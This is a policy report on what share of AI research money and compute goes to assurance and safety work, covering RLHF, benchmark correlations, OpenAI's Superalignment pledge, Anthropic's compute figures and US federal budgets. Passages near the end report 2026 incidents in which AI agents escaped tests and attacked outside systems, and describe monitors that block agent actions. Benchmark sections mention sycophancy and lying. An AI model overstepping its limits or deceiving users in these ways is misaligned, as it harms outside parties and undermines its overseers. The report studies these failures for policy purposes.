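In September 2026 Trump announced an accord with AI companies that includes internal and external reviews of their technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These reviews are assurance services, and they can only be as good as the methods available to the reviewers. The American position may also change. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of voters said in an exit poll that AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

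Narayanan and Kapoor would fund much more. They want governments to increase research on AI's risks, build early warning systems and collect reports of failures. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they call for heavy investment in resilience and describe governments' record so far as "underwhelming". They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic biology. They prefer these measures to restrictions on which models companies may release. Much of this, like the accident preparations Jackson recommends, would not be assurance research.

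Narayanan and Kapoor would also choose different research projects from many safety researchers. They doubt that training models to refuse harmful requests can ever be the main defence against misuse, because a marketer and a fraudster can ask for the same persuasive email. They would put more money into email filters and other defences outside the model, and into studying how criminals actually use AI. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) similarly recommends dealing with more urgent harms before existential risks, because researchers have limited resources.

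None of these writers proposes what share of investment should go to assurance. Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept a share calculated by Jones's method, because they think estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis. They prefer measures that would help however AI turns out. Better tests for rare, hidden or irreversible failures would be one such measure. An agency could move 5 to 10 percent of its AI research funds to this work, as Kraprayoon proposed, and still spend most of its money on applications.

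## Whether assurance research can be told apart from other AI research

An agency that wants to move 5 to 10 percent of its AI budget to assurance research must first decide which projects count. It can easily include a study of how to detect deception in a model and exclude a cheaper way to train a larger one. But much important work makes models both safer and more useful, and people who agree on what such a project did can still disagree about which budget should have paid for it.

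### Training from human feedback

OpenAI's work on human feedback is the best-known mixed case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how researchers trained GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word on web pages, to follow instructions helpfully and safely. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, they trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model would rate highly.

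The result, InstructGPT, was safer in some ways. On tasks that required using only the supplied text, it made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs, though it was not significantly less biased. It was also a much better product. The contractors preferred its answers to those of an equally large GPT-3 85 percent of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. A blog post from the time, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, said that this should interest people who cared only about capability.

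Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, later defended his early work on the method in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, but warned against treating progress with human feedback as progress in alignment. One commenter on the post guessed that ChatGPT, which also used human feedback, had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in capability research. The person who replied accepted that ChatGPT might have raised AI investment by that much, but guessed that this would bring human-level AI forward by only a week or two. The two also disagreed about whether ChatGPT would have done nearly as well if OpenAI had trained it on good example conversations instead. If it would have, human feedback added little to capability, and most of the $10 billion should not be attributed to it.

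### Robustness and accuracy

Robustness research raises the same problem. A self-driving car that recognises pedestrians in fog is safer, but it is also a better car, so its maker would want the improvement anyway.

*Safetywashing* shows that only some kinds of robustness rise with a model's ordinary accuracy at recognising images. It reports the correlation between two tests' rankings of the same models, where 100 percent means the same order, 0 means unrelated rankings and −100 percent means the reverse order. Scores on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are hard for models to classify, had a 97.9 percent correlation with ordinary accuracy, so anyone who builds a better image classifier will probably improve on ImageNet-A without trying. The correlation was −41.8 percent for resistance to images that an attacker has altered slightly to fool the model. Researchers call both adversarial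 robustness, so a grant for "robustness" could fund improvements that ordinary progress would bring anyway, or ones that it would not.

### Tests that become targets

A safety test can also turn into a capability target once developers start competing on it. GPQA is a set of very hard science questions. Its creators hoped it would help researchers study how people can get truthful answers from AI systems that know more than they do. But a developer can raise a model's score by making the model better at science, and *Safetywashing* found a 77.7 percent correlation between GPQA scores and general capability. Money spent creating GPQA could reasonably count as spending on assurance research, but most of the money spent raising scores on it probably should not.

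Some benchmarks reward behaviour that nobody wants. R-Judge asks a model to read records of what AI agents did and decide whether each record is unsafe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a model which always answers "unsafe" would score 0.690 on the benchmark's main measure. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) warns that fixed metrics invite this kind of gaming.

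*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the *Safetywashing* study by its authors, sets aside diagnostic benchmarks, which check whether a model has reached a given level of ability, and focuses on benchmarks whose scores researchers try to improve. Diagnostic work can also have uses besides assurance. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cautions that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model, rather than just testing for them, could be sensitive to share. A respondent to *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities, worried that forecasting AI's future abilities would help people develop harmful ones.

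### An early attempt to measure the overlap

*Safetywashing* aimed to settle such cases by measurement instead of argument. It collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and put the scores on a common scale. It then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 12 scores that varied most from model to model. This combination captured about 71 percent of the variation and became each model's capability score. For each safety benchmark, the paper arranged the scale so that higher meant safer, then calculated the correlation between the models' safety scores and their capability scores.

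| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages, for research on supervising AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
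| Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity | −87.5% |

The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other, and the researchers treated correlations below 40 percent as low. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. More capable models showed more knowledge of ethics but were also more likely to give answers that users wanted to hear.

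The result can depend on the scoring method as well as the property being scored. Calibration means that a model is as confident as it should be. Suppose one model is right 60 percent of the time and always claims to be 60 percent sure, while another is right 95 percent of the time and always claims to be 99 percent sure. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is slightly overconfident. Yet the first gets a worse Brier score, 0.24 compared with about 0.05 (lower is better), because the score adds p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers, to the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while a measure that uses only the gap had a correlation of 20.1 percent.

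These results describe benchmarks, so they cannot show whether a particular project improved safety or capability. A team could make one model more truthful without making it more capable, and its TruthfulQA score would still go up. A reader of the *Bitter Lesson* post objected that newer models might score well on both kinds of test because developers had applied more safety research to them. A co-author agreed that the correlations do not prove causation and might not hold for later models, but considered them a practical first step in identifying which safety problems will persist as models grow.

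The post recommends that safety researchers work on those problems and leave the rest to capability researchers, especially if safety compute is scarce. This is sensible advice for a funder with a small budget, but it depends on the improvement coming soon enough. A hospital that uses today's models can't wait for the next generation to stop inventing facts.

### Later studies

Some of the same researchers later showed that a well-designed benchmark can separate a safety property from capability. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) put a model in a situation that encourages a false answer, then ask it about the same fact in a neutral way to find out what it treats as true. They count a false answer as a lie only if it contradicts what the model treats as true, so a model that was wrong from the start is inaccurate but not dishonest. Across 27 models, training compute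 had a correlation of 87.3 percent with accuracy and −59.9 percent with honesty. A developer could therefore not expect a higher honesty score just from building a larger model.

Other follow-up work gives reasons to distrust any single correlation. Wang and colleagues found that models' average success on safe and unsafe records in R-Judge correlated 71 percent with their scores on a test of general knowledge. For success on safe records alone, the correlation was only 16 percent, though it had been 85 percent when they had tested only nine models. They also compared R-Judge with AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an AI agent completes. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, looked the safest of 18 on AgentHarm but was the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. AgentHarm's main score does not record whether the agent refused, so an agent too weak to finish a harmful task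 also looks safe.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and used 48 of them in the main analysis. Benchmarks that claimed to measure the same safety concept often ranked models differently. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias test that companies report for new models, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Results were clearer for tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and tests of whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. The two kinds of test measured distinct things, and models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

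Desai and colleagues also found that sharing a scoring format predicted whether two tests would produce similar rankings better than sharing a concept did. Part of the apparent boundary between safety and capability may therefore come from how researchers score their tests. Safety may consist of many separate properties, so weak agreement among safety tests doesn't necessarily mean that the tests are bad.

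The overlap is only partial, however. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that training aimed at safety made agents much less vulnerable than general improvements alone would explain. Some assurance research therefore produces safety gains that capability research would not, even if nobody can separate the two precisely.

### Four ways to classify a project

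The simplest method is to classify a project by its stated aim. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that research belongs to AI safety if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". Yu and colleagues used a similar definition to choose the 210 benchmarks they reviewed. A funder can apply this test before spending anything. It also keeps work on bias and privacy in the same field as work on catastrophes, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini want because the boundaries of a field affect whose concerns receive attention. But applicants can state whatever aim the funder wants, and *Safetywashing* lists grant applications among the places where capability work gets a safety label. The definition also covers much more than assurance methods, including proposals for laws.

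An outsider can use topic keywords to sort thousands of papers or government grants without asking anyone about their intentions. This method is repeatable and takes little effort, but it misses relevant work that uses other terms and includes irrelevant work that mentions the keywords.

*Safetywashing* favours judging research by its measured effect. Work counts as assurance research if it improves safety by more than general AI progress would. A measured effect is harder to fake than a stated aim, but a funder learns the result only after paying for the work, and somebody has to run a fair comparison.

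A funder can also ask whether the work would have happened anyway. Delaney and colleagues' warning about duplicating companies' research depends on this question. The test can exclude unnecessary spending, but it can also excuse harmful work. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* calls it dangerous to argue that advancing capability matters little if others would soon do the same. A reply in the discussion of Christiano's post made the related point that doing something sooner or differently still matters. The test also can't identify assurance research on its own, because a capability project that nobody else would fund passes it too.

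Suppose the company with 60 units of research compute already spends 6 on work that everyone accepts as assurance research. It spends another 4 on teaching a coding model to find and correct its own mistakes. The team says it aims to prevent faulty software from harming people. Its proposal uses the terms "code generation" and "self-correction", neither of which is on the keyword list. The new model makes 30 percent fewer serious errors than the old one, but an equally capable model without the special training would have made 20 percent fewer. The product team had planned to do three quarters of the work itself.

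| Test | How much of the project counts | Assurance share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | All 4 units | 16.7% |
| Topic keywords | None | 10% |
| Measured effect | A third, or 1.3 units | 12.2% |
| Would not have happened anyway | A quarter, or 1 unit | 11.7% |

The best test for whether research counts as assurance depends on the decision being made. A funder deciding whether to support a project should care most about how much its money adds and whether that addition makes people safer. Someone comparing hundreds of companies may have to settle for keywords. A project's stated aim is useful for inviting proposals, but a company shouldn't be able to meet a spending target just by describing its research as assurance.

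### Built in or funded separately

Some engineers would say this sorting is a mistake because assurance should be part of designing every application, as Batarseh and colleagues' definition implies. Yu and colleagues add that safety emerges from how systems, users and their surroundings interact, which suggests researchers in a separate laboratory will miss problems that people building a system for a hospital or a railway would see. Separation could also encourage the builders to treat safety as someone else's job.

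If engineers build assurance into a model, a company may accept worse performance for the sake of safety. That loss is part of its investment in assurance, but no count of money or staff would include it. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 with human feedback, its performance fell on some tests of reading and translation, a loss they call an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced the loss by mixing in some of the model's original training.

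The reply is that work without its own budget is easy to cut. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that fierce competition gives developers a reason to move both people and AI systems from safety research to capability research. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If developers replace their models twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation. Budgets create a similar pressure. A project manager with a budget of 100, of which 10 is for assurance, may find a month before launch that the project will overrun by 8. Cutting the assurance work lets the product launch on time, and any harm may appear only after the manager has moved on. These arguments are about incentives and do not measure how often managers cut such work.

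The team that builds a train-fault detector should test it as they go, since they know the trains and will have to fix any problems they find. But no single project team has much reason to pay for developing a new testing method that 50 other projects could use. Research on such methods needs protected money, even if the people doing it sit beside the engineers who build the applications.

### What an unclear boundary does to each rule

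An unclear boundary causes the most trouble for rules that set a percentage. Suppose that, of the company's 60 units of research compute, 6 are clearly assurance, 44 are clearly something else, and 10 are mixed. If the mixed work counts as assurance, the company must move 4 units to assurance to reach one third, or 14 to reach parity. If it doesn't count, the company must move 14 for one third or 24 for parity. Classifying the mixed work therefore changes the requirement by 10 units, as much as the choice between the two rules does.

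Some research serves both assurance and applications. If all of this mixed work counts toward a company's assurance quota, the company can meet much of the quota with projects it would fund for profit anyway. Counting none of it discourages useful work such as research on human feedback. A regulator could ask companies to report mixed work separately and set a lower minimum that only clear assurance work can meet. This would reduce disputes over classification, though companies would still have a reason to label mixed projects as clear assurance work.

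A funder can apply the marginal rule without deciding whether a project counts as assurance research. If a project prevents harm worth 3 and makes a product more useful by 4, its benefits total 7 whichever department pays for it. The funder also has to subtract any harm the project causes by speeding up dangerous capabilities, and the argument over ChatGPT shows how widely people's guesses about that harm can differ. The label does matter when an organisation gives its assurance and application teams separate budgets.

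Side effects also complicate break-even analysis in the same way. If the results of the $10 billion programme also made models more capable, and this added $5 billion to the $1 trillion of expected losses, the programme would have to prevent 1.5 percent of those losses to break even, instead of 1 percent. Any benefits from the extra capability would lower that figure.

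## How much companies and researchers give to assurance

Outside government, published figures for the share given to assurance range from 1 percent of Chinese AI papers to 12 percent of the compute for one part of Anthropic's research. OpenAI once promised 20 percent of a stock of compute. These figures don't show who gives the most, because each measures a different kind of work as a share of a different total.

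### Counting safety papers

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, part of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), made a very broad count and found that safety accounted for 2 percent of all AI research, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024). The observatory counted about 30,000 safety papers over five years, which implies a total of roughly 1.5 million AI papers.

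The researchers used metadata, or descriptive details, from a database of 260 million scholarly articles. They counted an article as safety research if "subject matter experts would consider" it highly relevant to the topic, so the result depends partly on judgment. They also included subjects such as bias, which made the count larger than one limited to existential risks.

Sorting errors matter a lot when a category is this rare. Suppose that 30,000 of 1.5 million papers concern safety, and that a sorting method finds 80 percent of them but also mislabels one in 200 of the other papers as safety papers. It would list 24,000 papers correctly and about 7,350 wrongly. The total of about 31,350 is close to the true 30,000, but nearly a quarter of the listed papers would not be about safety. A worldwide total could therefore be about right while the figures for particular countries or companies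 were quite wrong.

Semafor points out that CSET has received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity whose main backer is a prominent advocate of AI safety. That funding could give CSET a reason to make safety research look neglected, but its Georgetown researchers defined safety research broadly, which makes the field look larger than a narrow definition would.

American universities and companies contributed the most safety papers. American authors published 172,621 AI papers between 2017 and 2021, and 5 percent of them, or about 8,600, were on safety. China's share was 1 percent, so Chinese authors would have needed to publish about 860,000 AI papers to match the American number of safety papers. Worldwide, the number of safety papers more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, growing by at least 32 percent a year on average. Their share of AI research rose only if other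 AI papers increased more slowly.

The 2 percent figure is a poor guide to what companies do now, because most of the papers it covers came out before ChatGPT. Semafor notes that big technology companies have since published fewer papers and mostly keep their breakthroughs private. A later count could therefore show a decline in safety research at Google or Microsoft, which were among the biggest contributors in the Georgetown study, even if they did as much of it as before. OpenAI did not appear in the study as a major contributor to AI research.

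It is also debatable whether 30,000 papers is a small number. Semafor calls it significant for such a young technology and asks how many papers on car safety appeared before the Model T.

### Counting what companies publish

*How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety* looks only at what three leading developers put on their own websites: 59 blog posts from OpenAI between 2016 and 2025, 86 from Anthropic between 2021 and 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, whose current index starts in 2023. It uses a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. It then rounds the safety probability to yes or no and fits a curve for each company to show how the safety share changed over time.

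Rounding can hide a lot of mixed work. If ten posts each have a 40 percent chance of being about safety, the best guess is that four are, but rounding each post gives a count of zero. Titles can also mislead. The title of the InstructGPT paper does not mention safety, although safety was one of the project's aims.

The numbers are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so misclassifying one could change the safety share for a typical year by about 17 percentage points. According to the analysis, differences between Google DeepMind and the other two should not be given much weight, because adding a paper to an index is not the same as writing a blog post about it. A company that publicises its safety research and says little about the rest could look more committed to safety than one that lists everything.

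### OpenAI's promise of a fifth

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. According to Gan, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The pledge covered one branch of assurance research and did not include compute OpenAI secured later.

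That date matters because AI companies' compute grows quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 100 units when it makes the pledge, reserves 20 of them for four years, and doubles its total compute every year.

| Year of the pledge | All compute | Reserved for the team | Team's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Second | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Third | 400 | 20 | 5% |
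| Fourth | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |

Over the whole period, the team would receive about 5 percent of the company's compute. The wording could also mean that the team gets the equivalent of 20 units for a single year and has to spread it over four, in which case its share would be a little over 1 percent. Under either reading, the company could keep its promise while giving the team a share of its compute that shrinks every year.

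OpenAI apparently did not keep even the early part of the promise. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months after the announcement, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

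Unnamed sources are weaker evidence than accounts that outsiders can inspect, but their story fits what Leike said under his own name. A defender of OpenAI could reasonably argue that the company still had three years to deliver the rest, and that researchers in other groups continued to work on alignment. But without the team, outsiders would find it even harder to tell whether the compute was going to the work OpenAI had promised to support.

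Staff numbers fell too. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of human-level AI and that only about 16 remained. This was one former employee's estimate, and it left out people who worked on the safety of existing products. Only a few months earlier Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in an interview quoted by Semafor that AI safety would at some point be "mostly what we think about", but a prediction about the future doesn't give a safety team the computing power it needs now.

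### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic has published a measurement of how much of its research compute goes to safety work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes three measures of AI development: how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. In the week from 13 to 20 July, about 6 percent of the compute used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. For the part of the research that AI itself carried out, safety's share was about 12 percent.

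Anthropic sorted the work itself, on a best-effort basis. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that when compute advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability compute, and therefore called the figures conservative. This rule makes the 6 percent an underestimate if much of Anthropic's research serves both purposes equally. But work that mainly improves safety and helps capability a little can still count entirely as safety compute.

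A stricter rule would probably give a lower figure. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies count compute as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also improves safety. In their hypothetical company disclosure, 64 percent of all compute goes to capability research and 4 percent to other research, so other research makes up about 6 percent of research compute. This doesn't support Anthropic's figure, because the numbers are invented and the two definitions differ.

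The 12 percent figure also implies that AI-driven work used at most half of Anthropic's research compute. If it had used more, safety work in that part alone would have exceeded 6 percent of the total. If AI-driven work used a quarter, safety would have made up 4 percent of the remaining research compute, since a quarter of 12 plus three quarters of 4 is 6.

The gap between those two rates could raise Anthropic's safety share without anyone deciding to raise it. If AI-driven work grew from a quarter to three quarters of research compute and both rates stayed the same, the overall safety share would rise from 6 to 10 percent. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. That is a share of work, not compute, so it can't replace the hypothetical quarter in the calculation.

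The sample week in July may not have been typical, since a single large training run could temporarily lower the safety share. Mint reports that Anthropic plans to publish its measures regularly, which would help show whether that week was typical. Anthropic also plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations monitor such figures.

Anthropic measures compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in Wheatley's (2026) *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. However, an auditor can more easily check how many hours a chip ran than what it was used for. Anthropic also accepts that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The share of its researchers working on safety could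 therefore be well above 6 percent.

### What Anthropic told investors

Companies file a registration statement before they sell shares to the public, and misleading investors in it has legal consequences. Anthropic's statement describes compute as one shared pool and, Tom's Hardware reports, does not disclose how the company decides to divide it. In an earlier draft, Anthropic acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express.

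The filing's spending totals allow a rough conversion of the July figure into dollars. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. If 6 percent of that went to safety, Anthropic spent about $360 million on safety compute in six months, or 4 percent of its total compute spending. The one-third benchmark that Bengio and colleagues proposed for research budgets would be nearly $2 billion of the same $5.93 billion.

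The $360 million is a rough estimate. It extrapolates from one week in July to the previous six months, counts all internal use as research although employees also use Claude for other work, and leaves out salaries. A few hundred million dollars in half a year would still be a very large assurance programme by most standards, but it is a small part of what Anthropic spends on compute.

A lack of cash does not explain the small share. Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to the newsletter writer Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Compute is harder to get quickly, because the company buys most of it through multi-year commitments and customers want more than it can supply. A larger safety share would therefore have to come mainly from compute Anthropic already uses for something else.

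Anthropic also spends compute on assurance that is not research. An automatic monitor checks every action its research and engineering agents take before it is carried out. In August the monitor checked more than a billion decisions and blocked a little over 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automatic review, and about 50 cases reach a person.

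### The other developers

The main outside estimates of other companies' compute, from the research institute Epoch AI, include no figure as direct as Anthropic's. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch AI estimates the compute that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI use. The estimates separate research and development, which includes safety research, from inference (running finished models). A reader can therefore compare the companies' research compute but cannot derive an assurance share for Google DeepMind or Meta.

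Google's safety papers show that it does safety research, but counting papers doesn't show how many chips or people the work needed. Other developers may also differ from Anthropic. A company that regards safety as part of its identity might devote a larger share of its resources to it than its rivals do, but a rival with many more chips might do more safety research with a smaller share.

Even if every large developer published a figure like Anthropic's, much of the variation between the figures could come from differences in how companies label mixed work. Anthropic acknowledges that companies lack a standard method for calculating such figures.

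### What companies moved after the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents at more than one company reached outside systems they were not supposed to touch. The best-known case was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. After incidents of its own, Anthropic transferred about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That was nearly 3 percent of its staff, which numbered about 5,300 at the end of September, as Mowshowitz reports from the filing.

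That is a lot of engineers to take away from products in a short time, but it does not increase assurance research by the same amount. An engineer who closes a security hole or makes a service more reliable is usually applying known methods, and work on privacy and reliability can be ordinary product maintenance. Some of the 150 may invent new methods, such as better ways to contain an agent during a test. The July measurement was probably too early to reflect the transfer, and a later measurement of research compute might not reflect much of it either.

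Anthropic also delayed the training of a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* in The Indian Express. This is stronger evidence that the company will make sacrifices for safety. Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to remain competitive, so a delay could lose it customers. OpenAI said in September that it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and it released six. Publishing reports is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, but it gives outside researchers failures to study.

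People who trust companies to correct themselves can reasonably cite all of this as evidence. The companies found serious problems and gave up staff time and some speed to fix them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to work roughly this way, because a developer whose agents attack other businesses will worry about losing customers.

The timing supports the critics. The companies ran the tests from which their agents escaped and could have strengthened the barriers beforehand, but they moved resources only after outsiders were harmed. This shows that they can respond to a failure, but not that they invest enough to prevent the first one. OpenAI tried to invest early with its Superalignment pledge, but it dissolved the Superalignment team within a year.

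Fixing a problem also depends on diagnosing it correctly. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes Anthropic over a letter that blamed the incidents on misconfiguration, an explanation the company later walked back. More security engineers would be a sensible remedy if someone had simply set up a test badly. But if the models were also too willing to pursue a task beyond its limits, Anthropic would need research on how to train and test them differently, and moving product engineers would solve only part of the problem.

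Mowshowitz makes a similar distinction. He thinks Anthropic can probably fix its weaknesses if safety mainly requires careful operations and people who care about the result, but that the outlook is grim for every developer if the technical problems are much harder. The filing is only slightly reassuring about the second case. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to speed up its own research.

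The companies' behaviour so far fits a middle position. They correct failures that outsiders can see, but they act late, and the best-documented transfer of staff went to security and product work instead of research on problems that have not yet caused an incident. A researcher could test this against Anthropic's next compute figures. If the safety share rises well above 6 percent in weeks without a new incident, the company is probably correcting more than its most recent failure. The test also requires the figure for AI-driven work, since the total could rise to 10 percent just because AI was doing more of the research.

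## How the United States government has divided its AI research money

The United States government can pay for assurance research before an accident gives companies a reason to, but its main budget tables do not show how much it spends on this work. The best estimate comes from outside government and covers only computer science grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research in most fields. From 2018 to 2022, about 10 to 15 percent of the AI money in those grants went to making AI trustworthy.

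### A target for the whole budget

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, urged the government to double its non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. According to *Innovation Lightbulb*, an analysis from the think tank CSIS, the government spent about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, about a fifth of the $16 billion the commission had recommended for that year.

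The commission also asked for more research on making AI secure and robust, and for better ways to test and verify AI systems. Funding for this work depends on the size of the total budget as well as assurance's share of it. If the budget had reached $32 billion, 10 percent for assurance research would have been $3.2 billion, almost as much as the government spent on all non-defence AI research in 2025. One third of that 2025 spending would have been only $1.1 billion.

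American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, so federal money adds little to the total. CSIS argues that federal money still matters because companies concentrate on late-stage research and products. It names interpretability, cybersecurity and privacy as subjects that offer any one company little short-term return. The spillover argument therefore suggests that assurance should get a larger share of public money than of private money. But it also supports early-stage capability research, such as the work behind the first chatbot, in the 1960s, and advances in neural networks, both of which CSIS credits to federal funding.

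### Plans that list safety without pricing it

The government sets out its priorities in the National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which it published in 2016 and revised in 2019 and 2023. The 2023 version has nine strategies. The fourth is to ensure the safety and security of AI systems, and the sixth, on standards and benchmarks, also covers much assurance research. Others concern basic research, shared datasets, the AI workforce and partnerships with companies.

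The *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024) from the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy, lists 21 federal bodies and marks the strategies on which each makes "some level of effort". Eleven are marked for safety and security, compared with 18 for basic research. These marks can't be converted into shares of spending, because an agency with one small safety project gets the same mark as the Pentagon's DARPA, and a single project can count towards several strategies.

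The annual budget tables give dollar amounts, but they sort the money by technology. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026) divides federal computing research into 12 areas, one of which is AI, and estimates how much of the spending in the other 11 also involves AI. One of the six priorities it lists within the AI area is the security and resilience of AI systems, which includes research on interpreting and controlling them, but it gives no separate amount for any of the six. Other areas also include some assurance research. "Assured autonomy" is listed under networked physical systems, and safety tests for robots are listed under robotics, along with drones that inspect bridges.

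The tables show which agencies have the money. Each figure below adds an agency's spending in the AI area to its AI-related spending in the other areas.

| Agency | 2025 estimate | 2026 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | $1,265 million | $748 million | −41% |
| NSF | $890 million | $517 million | −42% |
| Energy Department, without its nuclear weapons agency | $560 million | $449 million | −20% |
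| Defense Department, without DARPA | $531 million | $394 million | −26% |
| DARPA | $324 million | $242 million | −25% |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | $56 million | $54 million | −3% |
| All others | $566 million | $419 million | −26% |
| Total | $4,191 million | $2,823 million | −33% |

Without DARPA and the rest of the Defense Department, the 2025 total is about $3.3 billion, which matches CSIS's figure. The National Institutes of Health received the largest share, 30 percent. Much of that probably went to medical applications, though some could have paid for ways to test medical AI. NIST, which received 1.3 percent, specialises in measurement and standards, so its AI work is probably the closest to pure assurance.

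The administration asked Congress to cut AI research funding by a third in 2026 but to leave NIST's part almost untouched. Congress ignored many of its requests. It gave NSF as a whole $8.8 billion and rejected a proposed cut of 57 percent, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*.

### Reading 500 grants

The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* estimated the assurance share at NSF by classifying a sample of grants. The analysts searched the public database of NSF's computer science directorate for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision", which returned about 1,000 grants for each fiscal year from 2018 to 2022, many of which had little to do with AI. They drew 100 at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts, and removed the grants that were not about AI. They sorted the rest by main aim into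 grants to make AI more capable, grants to apply it to subjects such as climate science, and four categories that counted as trustworthy AI.

| Category | Example of a project | Share of AI grant money |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | Training a vision model to ignore misleading patterns | About 6% a year |
| Interpretability | Finding which parts of a résumé affect a ranking algorithm | About 2% a year |
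| Fairness | Removing racial or gender bias from a model | About 2% a year |
| Privacy | Teaching a model without using private data | From 0.1% to about 5% |

The privacy figures come from the summary, but in the main text privacy's share rises from under 1 percent to over 6 percent. The four categories together received about 10 to 15 percent in most years, with no clear trend, although officials increasingly talked about trustworthy AI over the period.

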